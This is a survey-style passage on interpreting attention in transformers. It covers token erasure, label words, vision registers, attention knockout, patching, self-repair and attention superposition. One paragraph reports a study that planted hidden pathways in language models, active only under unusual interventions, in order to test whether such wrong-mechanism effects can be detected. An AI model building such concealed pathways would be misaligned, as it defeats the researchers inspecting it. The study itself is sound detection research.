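Some positions seem to lose their token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on the hidden vectors of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to pick out, from the model's whole vocabulary, the token at a position or one of its neighbours. When they tested the classifiers on factual prompts, accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a subject, such as "Wars" in *Star Wars*, both for that token and for the ones before it. The same drop appeared at the last fragment of long words, but not at other tokens. For example, it appeared at "astern" in "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

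Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model overwrites the fragments with a representation of the whole name or word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) supports this with an experiment that artificially splits ordinary words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The vector at "ts" came to resemble the model's vector for the unsplit word, most often in the middle layers. A head that attends to "ts" in those layers reads something close to "cats". This fits the concept heads described earlier, which attend to "ane" and copy "windowpane".

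"Erasure" may be too strong a word. The classifiers were trained on tokens of all kinds, so they could miss information that the model had moved to a different direction, and the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that some difference always remains. The pattern is also a less reliable sign of word formation in Llama-3-8b than in the older Llama-2-7b. When Feucht and colleagues used it to find word-like units in Wikipedia articles automatically, 44.9 percent of the sequences for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names. Only 5 percent were for Llama-3-8b, though the rest included set phrases and other longer expressions.

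### Label words that collect their examples

A position can also keep information about its own token while gathering much more from other tokens. Prompts that teach a task by example often end each example with a label, as in "Review: … Sentiment: Positive". *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes that these labels collect information from their examples in early layers, and that the answer position receives it from them in later layers.

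"Label Words Are Anchors" studied GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on four classification tasks. It measured the importance of each link between positions by multiplying the attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Links from the text of the examples in the prompt to their label words were prominent in early layers, and links from the label words to the answer position dominated later. Blocking the label words from attending to anything before them in the first five layers changed many of the models' answers. Doing so in the last five layers, or to random other words, made little difference.

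In late layers, the weight that the answer position gave each label word also predicted the model's choice of label fairly well, with an AUC of almost 0.8 (0.5 would be chance). But that would also happen if heads simply copied the word "Positive". To find out whether the label's position held more than the word, Wang and colleagues removed the examples and gave the model a short substitute. They measured how often its answer matched the one it gave with the full examples:

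| Substitute for the examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the labels and formatting | 51.1% | 53.5% |
| Stored vectors of formatting and random words | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, best of 20 random choices | 57.5% | 71.1% |
| Stored vectors of formatting and labels | 79.5% | 89.1% |

"Formatting" means recurring parts such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The stored vectors come from a run with the full examples, so unlike the bare text, they can contain content from the reviews. With the vectors of formatting and labels, GPT-J's accuracy was 55.6 percent, close to its 56.8 percent with the full examples.

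This is good evidence that the stored vectors hold more than the words at their positions. It is weaker evidence that the label words hold all of the extra content, since the model also computed the formatting vectors after processing the reviews. Combining stored formatting vectors with the bare text of the labels would have separated the contribution of the formatting from that of the labels, but the comparison did not include this.

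### Background patches used as storage

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed that the attention maps of many vision transformers had bright spots in uninformative parts of the image. In a 40-layer DINOv2 model, about 2.4 percent of image patches ended up with exceptionally long vectors. These outliers began to stand out around layer 15 and appeared mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

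Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict a patch's position, its pixels and the image's class from these vectors. The models found a normal patch's position 41.7 percent of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8 percent of the time. They were also worse at reconstructing an outlier's pixels. Yet they identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1 percent accuracy from a single outlier, compared with 17.1 percent from a normal patch. The gap was much smaller on the general ImageNet benchmark, at 69.0 against 65.8 percent.

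*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) concludes that large models reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image. In a photo of an aircraft, a head that gives a large weight to such a patch of sky may therefore be reading information about the aircraft. These patches are outliers with unusually large activations, which *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces to a small set of neurons.

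Darcet and colleagues then trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The outliers disappeared and the attention maps became smoother. A method that finds objects from the model's features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark with DINOv2, but got slightly worse with another model, OpenCLIP.

A smoother map can still be incomplete. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) writes the output at the token used for classification as

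$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

A heatmap drawn over the image shows only the weights in the left sum. It omits whatever the classification token receives from the registers, even if that content came from the patches.

Registers vary in what they store. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a decoder to rebuild images from four registers alone, and it recovered some colour and texture but few objects or spatial details. This shows what a newly trained decoder can extract, which may differ from what the original model's heads use. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examined image generators in which an image's class could be identified from some registers with an accuracy of about 0.9. For the registers with the longest vectors, accuracy was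 only about 0.02. These registers were nearly empty sinks, whereas the longest vectors in DINOv2 were rich in content, so a large weight or a long vector doesn't show that a position is storing anything.

### A variable that no token supplies

One could at least hope to trace a label word's extra content back to particular words in its example. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied something that no single word supplies: the language of a passage. Each prompt has a table that assigns letters to four languages, such as K to Japanese, followed by a three-sentence passage in one of them. Everything up to this point is identical across five versions of the prompt, which then ask the model to

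- continue the passage,
- name its language,
- give the letter for its language,
- say whether the passage contains a question mark, or
- treat the language as a different one from the table and give that letter.

Mazaheri's main model, Qwen3.6-27B, has 64 layers. Only the letter version of the task requires the passage's language, but the model answered the letter and question-mark versions equally well, with 94 percent accuracy, so any difference between them at the end of the prompt, which reads "Answer:", is unlikely to reflect task difficulty.

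To find where the language arrives, Mazaheri replaced the vectors at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, with vectors from a prompt about a passage in another language. Three to five layers later, a "Jacobian lens" translated the result into scores for words:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

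$J_\ell$ measures how a small change in a layer-$\ell$ vector affects the final vector on average. If the replacement carries the other language, that language's name should move up the ranking.

It moved up 25 to 38 times as much after a replacement at layer 39 as after one at any layer well below it, depending on how Mazaheri paired the prompts. Replacing only the attention output in that layer had 85 percent of the effect of replacing the whole vector, while replacing the feed-forward network's output had the opposite effect. In the question-mark version, replacing the attention output at layer 39 had about one sixteenth as large an effect. The information that attention brings to the "Answer:" position at that layer therefore depends on what the prompt asks, even though the passage is the same.

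In the question-mark version, a linear classifier could still identify the language from that position with 57.5 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent by chance. So some of the information reaches that position whether or not the task needs it, and the model doesn't necessarily use it. Replacing the attention output at layer 39 changed the lens's ranking almost as much as replacing the whole vector, but it made the model choose the letter for the other language in only 1 of 80 cases, compared with 29 for the whole vector.

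How the language information reaches the position is only partly known. Replacing vectors did not transfer the language at any stretch of the passage Mazaheri tried, so its source remains unidentified. The mid-depth window also appeared at a similar relative depth in a second model, Gemma-4-31B, but Mazaheri did not test whether attention was responsible there.

### A full stop read by the answer position

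Punctuation has almost no content of its own, which makes it easier to distinguish a token's own content from what its position has gathered from other tokens. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model must predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". In Pythia-2.8b, the relevant heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about that person.

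In one experiment, researchers kept the attention patterns fixed and replaced value vectors with ones from stories where the attitudes were reversed. Replacing the vectors at both the phrases that stated the attitudes and the commas after them reduced the right answer's lead by 75 percent. Replacing only those at the phrases reduced it by 38 percent, and only those at the commas by 37 percent. In another version with full stops, they inserted irrelevant text after each phrase. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases without this text, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 tokens of it.

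Models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on logic puzzles and set vectors to zero at chosen positions. Full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Even the GPT-2 result is weaker evidence that punctuation stores information than it seems, because the question mark was sufficient by itself in the last five layers, and in their sample puzzle it is the last token, where the answer would form anyway. Swapping the vector at the first full stop is a better test, since that position comes well before the question. This transferred the first sentence's content most successfully at layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek, but had almost no effect in Gemma.

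To see what the different readings make of such a full stop, take "John hates parties." and suppose that vectors have just two entries, one for punctuation and one for John's attitude. The vector at "hates" is $(0, -1)$ and the full stop starts as $(1, 0)$. An early head at the full stop gives "hates" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2. It copies only the second entry, so the full stop becomes $(1, -0.8)$. A later head at the answer position gives the full stop a weight of 0.7, "hates" 0.1, and the first token, whose value is zero, 0.2. It also copies only the second entry:

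$$0.7 \times (-0.8) + 0.1 \times (-1) = -0.56 - 0.10 = -0.66$$

The result is negative, so the model predicts "nervous". About 85 percent of that result comes from the full stop's position, but none of it comes from the punctuation mark itself.

| Reading | What it reports about the later head | What one still has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | The full stop matters most | How the answer changes if one replaces each token |
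| Routing | The head copies mainly from the full stop's position | What the vector there contains |
| Mixing | That position supplied 0.56 of the 0.66 | Where its content came from |
| Flow, by rollout | "hates" scores 0.19 and the full stop 0.21 | Which content the later head uses |
| Matching | Something at the full stop's position fits the query | Which feature fits, and which head wrote it |

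The rollout scores are based on the assumptions that the residual stream supplies half of each layer's output, and that "hates" and the answer position attend only to themselves in the early layer. Rollout passes some of the credit back to "hates", but leaves more with a punctuation mark that contributed nothing.

Three replacements would correct this interpretation. Giving the full stop the vector it would have after "John loves parties", with the later weights fixed, changes the sum to +0.46 and reverses the answer. Changing "hates" to "loves" in the text but keeping the full stop's original vector gives −0.46, so the answer stays the same. Changing the word and recomputing every vector that depends on it gives +0.66, if the weights stay the same. Together, these results show that the attitude originates at "hates" and reaches the answer mostly through the full stop.

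The routing and mixing readings don't depend on a position standing for its token, because they describe what one layer takes from the vectors it receives. The matching reading doesn't depend on this either when it is described in terms of features, as Kamath and colleagues do. But saying that a head links objects to their verbs assumes that positions still stand for their words. For BERT, the 93 percent recovery rate makes such word labels a reasonable first guess, though less so for the last fragment of a name.

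Tracing information back to the input requires more than identifying the token at each position. In the example, the first entry of $(1, -0.8)$ is enough to identify the full stop perfectly, but the later head used only the second entry. Claiming that content flowed from a particular word therefore requires measuring what each intermediate position held and what the next head took from it. For a property like the language of a passage, even a complete trace might not lead back to any one word.

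## What happens when an attention link is cut

In the "John hates parties" example, replacing one vector at a time showed which route the attitude took to the answer. Researchers run similar tests on trained models by blocking a link between two positions, or copying a vector from one run into another, and measuring how the output changes. These tests can also show whether the links with large attention weights are the ones the answer depends on.

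### Blocking a link

The usual method is attention knockout, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the probability of its answer.
2. Choose the links to block, such as those from the last position to the words of a name, and a range of layers.
3. Run the model again, setting the scores of those links to minus infinity before the softmax in every head of those layers.
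4. Compare the two probabilities.

Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, a blocked link from position $i$ to source $k$ gets a weight of exactly 0, and the other weights grow to fill the gap:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \neq k} \exp(s_{im})} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{ik}}$$

As the formula shows, this is the same operation as Serrano and Smith's erasure of a weight after the softmax. It changes the weights of all other attention connections but not their scores. *Back to the Question* (2026), which uses knockouts to study how distracting images mislead a vision-language model, describes those connections simply as unchanged.

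If $\bar o_i$ is the head's output from the remaining sources, blocking the link changes the output by

$$a_{ik}\,\big(\bar o_i - f(x_k)\big)$$

Setting the source's value to zero keeps all the weights and changes the output by $-a_{ik} f(x_k)$. Geva and colleagues consider this equivalent to blocking the link for the purpose of stopping information, and both methods do stop the content of $k$. But if the link has a weight of 0.3 and the weighted average of the other sources' vectors equals $f(x_k)$, blocking the link changes nothing, while zeroing the value shortens the output by 30 percent. For a sink with a value near zero, zeroing the value changes little, but blocking the link changes the output because it opens the gate that Fu and colleagues describe.

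When a link is cut, its weight goes to the remaining sources in proportion to the weights they already had, so a sink among them may absorb most of it. In one example from *VisiPruner* (2025), image tokens that acted as sinks had a total weight of 0.053. Removing them increased the weight on the text sinks by 0.051.

A larger change in one layer doesn't always mean a larger change in the final output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared blocking attention links to the first token with zeroing that token's value, in a model that controls a robot. Blocking the links changed the attention layers' output more on average, but zeroing the value changed the robot's final action more from all 15 starting states.

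### Copying vectors between runs

Residual patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. One runs the model on both, then runs the second prompt again, but with the vector at a chosen position and layer copied from the first run. If $m$ is the lead of the first prompt's answer, the share of the difference that the copied vector restores is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{second}}}{m_{\text{first}} - m_{\text{second}}}$$

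A value near 1 means that the copied vector contains nearly everything needed to restore the first answer. It doesn't show which link brought that content to the position, or which links later layers use to read it. A knockout shows that the answer depends on a particular link in particular layers, but not what the link carries.

A knockout can also miss a dependence. Blocking a link in layer 20 may have little effect because the same information already crossed in layer 15 or travels through a third position. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and reduce it by blocking the link in several consecutive layers.

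### How a fact reaches the answer

Geva and colleagues used knockouts to study how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 model and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. They blocked the last position's links in windows of 9 layers for GPT-2 and 5 for GPT-J.

Blocking the links to the subject, "Beats Music", lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the links to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about what the sentence asks for before information about the subject.

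To see what information reached the last position, they translated each attention layer's output there into token scores. In GPT-2, the answer was the top token in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of the sentences. That share fell to 30.2 percent when they blocked the links to the subject and to 31.5 percent when they blocked the links to the other words. It was 44.4 percent when the last position could attend only to itself and the subject's last token.

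The heads did more than copy a word. Geva and colleagues translated the subject's vector in the same way, just before a layer extracted the answer, and found that the answer ranked about 1,000th on average. The link carried a fact about the company, but a heatmap would show only that the last position attended to "Music".

Much of the content at the subject's last token came from feed-forward layers. Cancelling the early feed-forward updates there reduced the share of subject-related words among the vector's top tokens by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent. In Qwen-based models, however, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more at that position than feed-forward layers do.

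### An option's name against its description

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) combines knockouts with patching and compares the results with attention weights. It studies Laya, a 28-layer encoder that reads a text and chooses among several options, such as which department should handle a complaint. Each option consists of a marker token, a short name and a one-sentence description, and the model computes one score at each marker.

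One test of whether the model follows names or descriptions moves every name to the next option's description. If the model then chooses the option with the right name and the wrong description, it has taken the "name shortcut". A fine-tuned version of Laya did this on 66.9 percent of 320 test questions.

Blocking the links from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced the shortcut rate to 16.2 percent. With the names back in their proper places, the same cut lowered accuracy only from 90.3 to 90.0 percent. Blocking the links from markers to descriptions raised the shortcut rate to 86.2 percent. As controls, Khan and colleagues blocked six other kinds of link, and none changed the rate by more than 5.9 points in any window of four layers. The drop to 16.2 percent therefore doesn't come simply from blocking links in those layers.

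Patching, which copied vectors from a run with the original names, located the transfer in nearly the same layers. On the questions used to select the layers, copying the markers' vectors restored at most 4 percent of the difference up to layer 12, and 90 percent at layer 16. Copying the names' vectors restored 93 percent at layer 12, 17 percent at layer 20 and nothing at layer 24, by which point the information had already reached the markers.

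Khan and colleagues wrote down predictions in advance, and nine of the twelve they could score failed. They had expected the markers to get information from the names in the first eight layers, but blocking the links there lowered the shortcut by at most 0.6 points. They had also expected ten heads to account for at least half of the total effect of removing heads one at a time, but the top ten accounted for 29 percent. The study tested one architecture on synthetic questions, so the exact layers may differ in other models.

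### When other parts make up for the loss

A cut may have little effect because other parts of the model compensate, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual heads in the later layers of several models, though the repair was incomplete.

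The best-studied case is the backup heads that take over from the name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that when the name movers were removed, eight backups increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the correct name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the repair in this task to two heads that normally lower the names' scores but have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

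"Backup" suggests that a component switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already working against the removed part, and that removing it merely releases them. They asked four language models whether statements were true. In each model, they adjusted the one or two neurons that mattered most for the verdict, on a scale where $\lambda = 1$ is a neuron's normal activity and $\lambda = -1$ is its activity on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component $r$ supported the correct verdict:

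$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

This support followed a sloping line in 68 of 81 cases, whereas it would have stayed flat and then jumped if compensation switched on only after a failure. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the support at other settings fairly well. The slope was negative in 52 of these cases, so the component supported the correct verdict more as the main neurons' signal weakened. Seven of the ten testable heads in the indirect object circuit behaved this way too. Gong and colleagues' figures fit this account in one respect, since the backups were already contributing 0.57 before the name movers were removed.

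On either account, the drop after a cut understates what the link or head contributed. One remedy is to hold later components at their normal outputs during the cut. When Gong and colleagues did this to the eight backups, the correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57. Another is to remove the main heads first and then retest each remaining head. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

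Cutting a link also changes the length of the residual stream vector, so normalisation rescales everything else in it. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the normalisation factors fixed at their usual values. The AUC rose to 0.983, which shows that rescaling had not produced the result.

### Unusual internal states

Blocking a link or copying a vector can put a model into a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model's natural vectors all lie within a circle of radius $r$, and someone combines the first entry of $(r, 0)$ with the second entry of $(0, r)$. The result, $(r, r)$, is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, so it lies outside the circle. The paper found that several common interventions produce such vectors in real models.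 The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and that pathway may produce the answer the researcher expected.

Setting a component to zero can be surprisingly extreme. On the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, setting its activity to $v$ corresponds to

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the average of its activity on the two matching prompts, and $\Delta$ is its activity on the opposite prompt minus its activity on the original one. If the activity is 5 on a true statement and 4 on the false version, zero corresponds to $\lambda = -9$. The change is then five times the natural difference between the two statements. Replacing the activity with its average over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt, is usually milder, but the size of the change still varies from case to case.

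Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether one can detect interventions that work through the wrong mechanism. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed later layers out of their usual range. Measuring the altered vector's distance from natural ones didn't help detect these interventions. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the two distance measures from earlier work did worse than chance in all four models.

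A better test was to rerun the intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same output. If the effect disappears, it depended on unusual activity. The test identified the wrong route with AUCs between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their activities was unusual.

In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one optimised method on a task about singular and plural verbs. Liu and Chen tested only interventions that replace vectors, so these rates may not apply to knockouts.

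### Content that has a substitute

Sometimes a link carries the answer, but cutting it has almost no effect because the answer also arrives another way. Laya shows this. Blocking the markers' links to the names in all 28 layers lowered accuracy on the full set of 951 ordinary questions only from 86.4 to 86.3 percent, because the descriptions lead to the same answer. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions, the model still got 83.8 percent right, but blocking the name links then reduced accuracy to 12.7 percent.

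More generally, the effect of cutting one part depends on the state of the others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that patching measures a component's own effect together with its interactions with other components. In the indirect object circuit, this makes some components look unimportant and others more important than they are. Researchers can expose a substitute by cutting both routes together, or by removing the substitute from the input, as Khan and colleagues did.

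How much a model depends on one attention link can differ even between very similar tasks. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state depends on the order of the moves. When the researchers changed that part inside the model without changing the written text, the model mostly applied the next move to the altered state.

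The researchers then cut links to trace how the alteration reached the next prediction. For one set of rules, cutting a single link in layer 22 removed 94 percent of the alteration's effect, and restoring that link's contribution brought the effect back. Cutting comparable links that carried a different part of the state had no such effect. For the other rules, no single component accounted for more than 24 percent of the effect, but cutting a route of four links removed 68.7 percent. Cutting links only one at a time would have made this route look unimportant.

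### Choosing a fair comparison

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, used attention patterns to choose which links to cut. They scored each link by its attention weight times the length of the source's value vector. Starting at the answer position, they took the 15 highest-scoring incoming links, then repeated the step from the positions those links came from, for four steps in total. They excluded links to the first token and links from a position to itself.

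They then set the weights of these links to zero, rescaled the rest, and compared the damage with that from cutting equally many random links. One task was to continue a repeated phrase, and the other was the indirect object task, with 100 prompts for each model. The drops are in the score of the correct word for repeated phrases and in the correct name's lead for indirect objects:

| Task | Model | Drop, chosen links | Drop, random links | Prompts where random links did at least as much damage |
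|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase | GPT-2 small | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Repeated phrase | GPT-2 medium | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Repeated phrase | Pythia-410M | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 medium | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-410M | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

The chosen links clearly matter, and finding them takes only one run of the model, whereas removing each head of GPT-2 small in turn takes 145 runs. But the comparison with random links is a weak test. The direct effect of a cut is proportional to the link's weight, and most random links have weights close to zero, so cutting them could do little damage. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that part of the gap comes from the amount of attention removed, and that they have not measured how much. A fairer control would cut other links with the same total weight.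 The results show that links with large weights matter more than links with negligible ones, but not that the method can identify which of several links with large weights matters most.

Stricter controls can change a conclusion. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) used half of the examples to choose the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most harmed the copying of repeated words. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the five heads matter. But removing them also harmed arithmetic, and a larger repeat of the experiment found no reliable sign that they mattered especially for copying.

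Huang also found a programming error that is easy to make. The code zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads, so it didn't remove any single head. The effects it measured were almost unrelated to the correct ones, with a correlation of 0.057, and none of the five heads it ranked as most important were in the correct top five.

### Where weights predict the effect of a cut

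Khan and colleagues measured both the attention weights and the effect of cutting for the same links. Across 13 windows of four layers, the weight that markers gave to their own names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how much blocking those links reduced the shortcut. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the correlation rests on fewer than 13 independent measurements.

Across the 448 heads, the correlation between a head's weight on the name and its effect was 0.01. The head with the second-largest effect put almost no weight on the names. It may act earlier in the computation, for example by helping later heads find the name.

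However, the two correlations differ in method as well as scale. For the layers, Khan and colleagues blocked the links to the names, but for the heads they replaced each head's entire output with an average, which also removes everything else the head carries. Most heads also had tiny effects, measured on only 80 questions, so much of the ranking may be noise. Among the 20 heads with the largest effects, four gave the names more than 30 percent of their attention, compared with about one expected by chance. A head that puts a large weight on the name is therefore somewhat more likely to be influential, although most influential heads don't do this. Blocking the name links separately in each head would be a better test.

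Comparing different kinds of link gives a worse result for total weight:

| What the markers attend to | Average share of their attention | Name shortcut after blocking these links in layers 14 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 24.9% | 66.6% |
| The text to be classified | 23.1% | 67.5% |
| The option's own name | 8.2% | 16.2% |
| The option's own description | 3.7% | 86.2% |

Without any cut, the shortcut rate was 66.9 percent. Links to the question and the text receive the most attention, but blocking them makes almost no difference. The model needs the text to classify it, yet accuracy stayed at 90.3 percent even when Khan and colleagues blocked the markers' direct links to the text in every layer. The text's content must therefore reach the markers through other positions, such as the names and descriptions.

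Part of the problem is that the text and the question contain many more tokens than the names and descriptions. Relative to their share of the tokens, names and descriptions together receive about 3.6 times as much attention, the question 1.7 times as much, and the text less than half as much. Ranking links by weight per token therefore puts the influential ones first in this case, though it still overstates the question's influence.

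Models with similar attention weights can also behave very differently. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on examples with misleading names, and it took the shortcut on only 11.2 percent of the test questions. The weight its markers gave to names still followed almost the same profile across layers, with a correlation of 0.96. Blocking the links to the descriptions raised the shortcut rate to 55.9 percent. The weights correctly showed that the markers still drew information from the names, but not that information from the descriptions now outweighed it.

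Weights have predicted the effects of cuts best when researchers compared the same kind of link across layers, or large weights with negligible ones. For single tokens in simple retrieval tasks, Jin and colleagues' best single route predicted the effect of replacing a token nearly as well as a second replacement did. Weights have done much worse at ranking individual heads or different kinds of link. Summing the weights of many heads may help because the total doesn't depend on which head does the copying.

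## Whether single heads can be read, and whether training can make them readable

Adding up the weights of many heads loses the main appeal of the routing reading, which is that one head does one job and its heatmap shows that job. Name movers and induction heads fit that picture well. Often, though, a job is spread across many heads. For the option names in Laya, the top ten heads accounted for only 29 percent of the effect. If several heads share each job and each head has several jobs, which researchers call attention superposition, a single head's pattern may be the wrong thing to read.

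### Three phrases in two heads

As explained earlier, a single head can't complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay" without confusing the two. Two heads can handle one phrase each, and between them they can also manage a third, "keep … under wraps". Suppose they raise the scores of the next word by these amounts when they attend to "keep":

| Current word | Heads that attend to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
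|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | Head 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| "at" | Head 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| "under" | Both | 3 | 3 | 4 |

After "under", the two heads together favour "wraps", although neither does alone. Anyone who studied only head 1 would call it a "mind" head and see its attention from "under" as a mistake.

In May 2023, Anthropic reported that small one-layer transformers do something similar. When the training data contained more incompatible phrases of this kind than the model had heads, the model used at least two heads for each phrase.

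A second toy model, which Anthropic described in January 2024, squeezes five "true" heads into two. Each true head $m$ has a pattern $A^m$ and a content matrix $W^m$, and the model learns one table of numbers, $M$, that blends both the patterns and the matrices. The two blended heads then compute

$$\sum_k \Big(\sum_m M_{km}A^m\Big)\otimes\Big(\sum_n M_{kn}W^n\Big)=\sum_{m,n}(M^TM)_{mn}\;A^m\otimes W^n$$

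The terms with $m = n$ are the original heads. The others are interference, pairing one head's pattern with another's content. Some interference is unavoidable, because five columns with two entries each cannot all be perpendicular. It does little harm if the patterns and matrices consist mostly of zeros, since a wrong pairing then rarely moves any information. Consistent with this, Anthropic saw few signs of superposition when the content matrices were dense. But this model is given the patterns and can blend them freely, so it doesn't show that queries, keys and a softmax could produce the blended patterns.

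### Shared jobs in language models

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model. They imitated its attention layers with 100,000 features, each of which moves between positions according to its own fixed blend of the heads' patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the imitation needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. That alone is weak evidence of superposition, because a blend can always fit at least as well as a single head. The one-head features were also harder to understand and more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens, which is stronger evidence.

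A single job may also be spread across layers. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. Jermyn and colleagues present all of this as preliminary. They also found that features for induction relied mainly on the known induction heads, so some jobs do seem to have dedicated heads.

A single head may also have several functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that removing such a head shows that it matters but not what it does. Huang found, for example, that removing heads chosen for their role in copying also harmed arithmetic.

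However, a head that seems to do several jobs can be doing one general job. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compare "banana" with a colour also help to check sums such as "18+5=23". Both tasks require the model to judge whether two things fit together. Scaling the output of one of these heads could reverse the model's answer, so a single head can matter even when several share a job. Kamath and colleagues caution that their labels for heads apply only to the prompt they studied.

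Bushnaq and colleagues give the clearest example of heads sharing a mechanism. One of the six heads in their small model's second layer looks like a standard previous-token head, but it gives the previous token only about 60 percent of its attention. It also helps the model look back to punctuation and line breaks. When they removed a single piece of the layer's query matrix, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference. Several heads therefore share the piece responsible for this behaviour, which is strongest in the apparent previous-token head.

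The heads seem to read different parts of the residual stream, so together they may carry more from the previous token than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak. They also distinguish sharing from superposition, a term they reserve for layers that do more jobs than they have heads. Their pieces describe the model imperfectly. When the model ran with only the pieces marked as necessary for each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12 percent of its training.

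### Splitting a layer into thousands of heads

If heads are the wrong unit, one can try to learn a better one. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained replacements for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, using 800 million tokens for each model. Their method, Lorsa, imitates a layer's output with thousands of very simple heads. Each reads one number from a source and writes along one direction $w_o$:

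$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_o$$

Only the heads with the largest $z_i$ contribute at a given position. These are 64 of about 6,000 heads per layer in Pythia and 128 of about 32,000 in Llama. The separate terms of $z_i$ show what activated a head, since they combine the attention weight with the content, as in the mixing reading.

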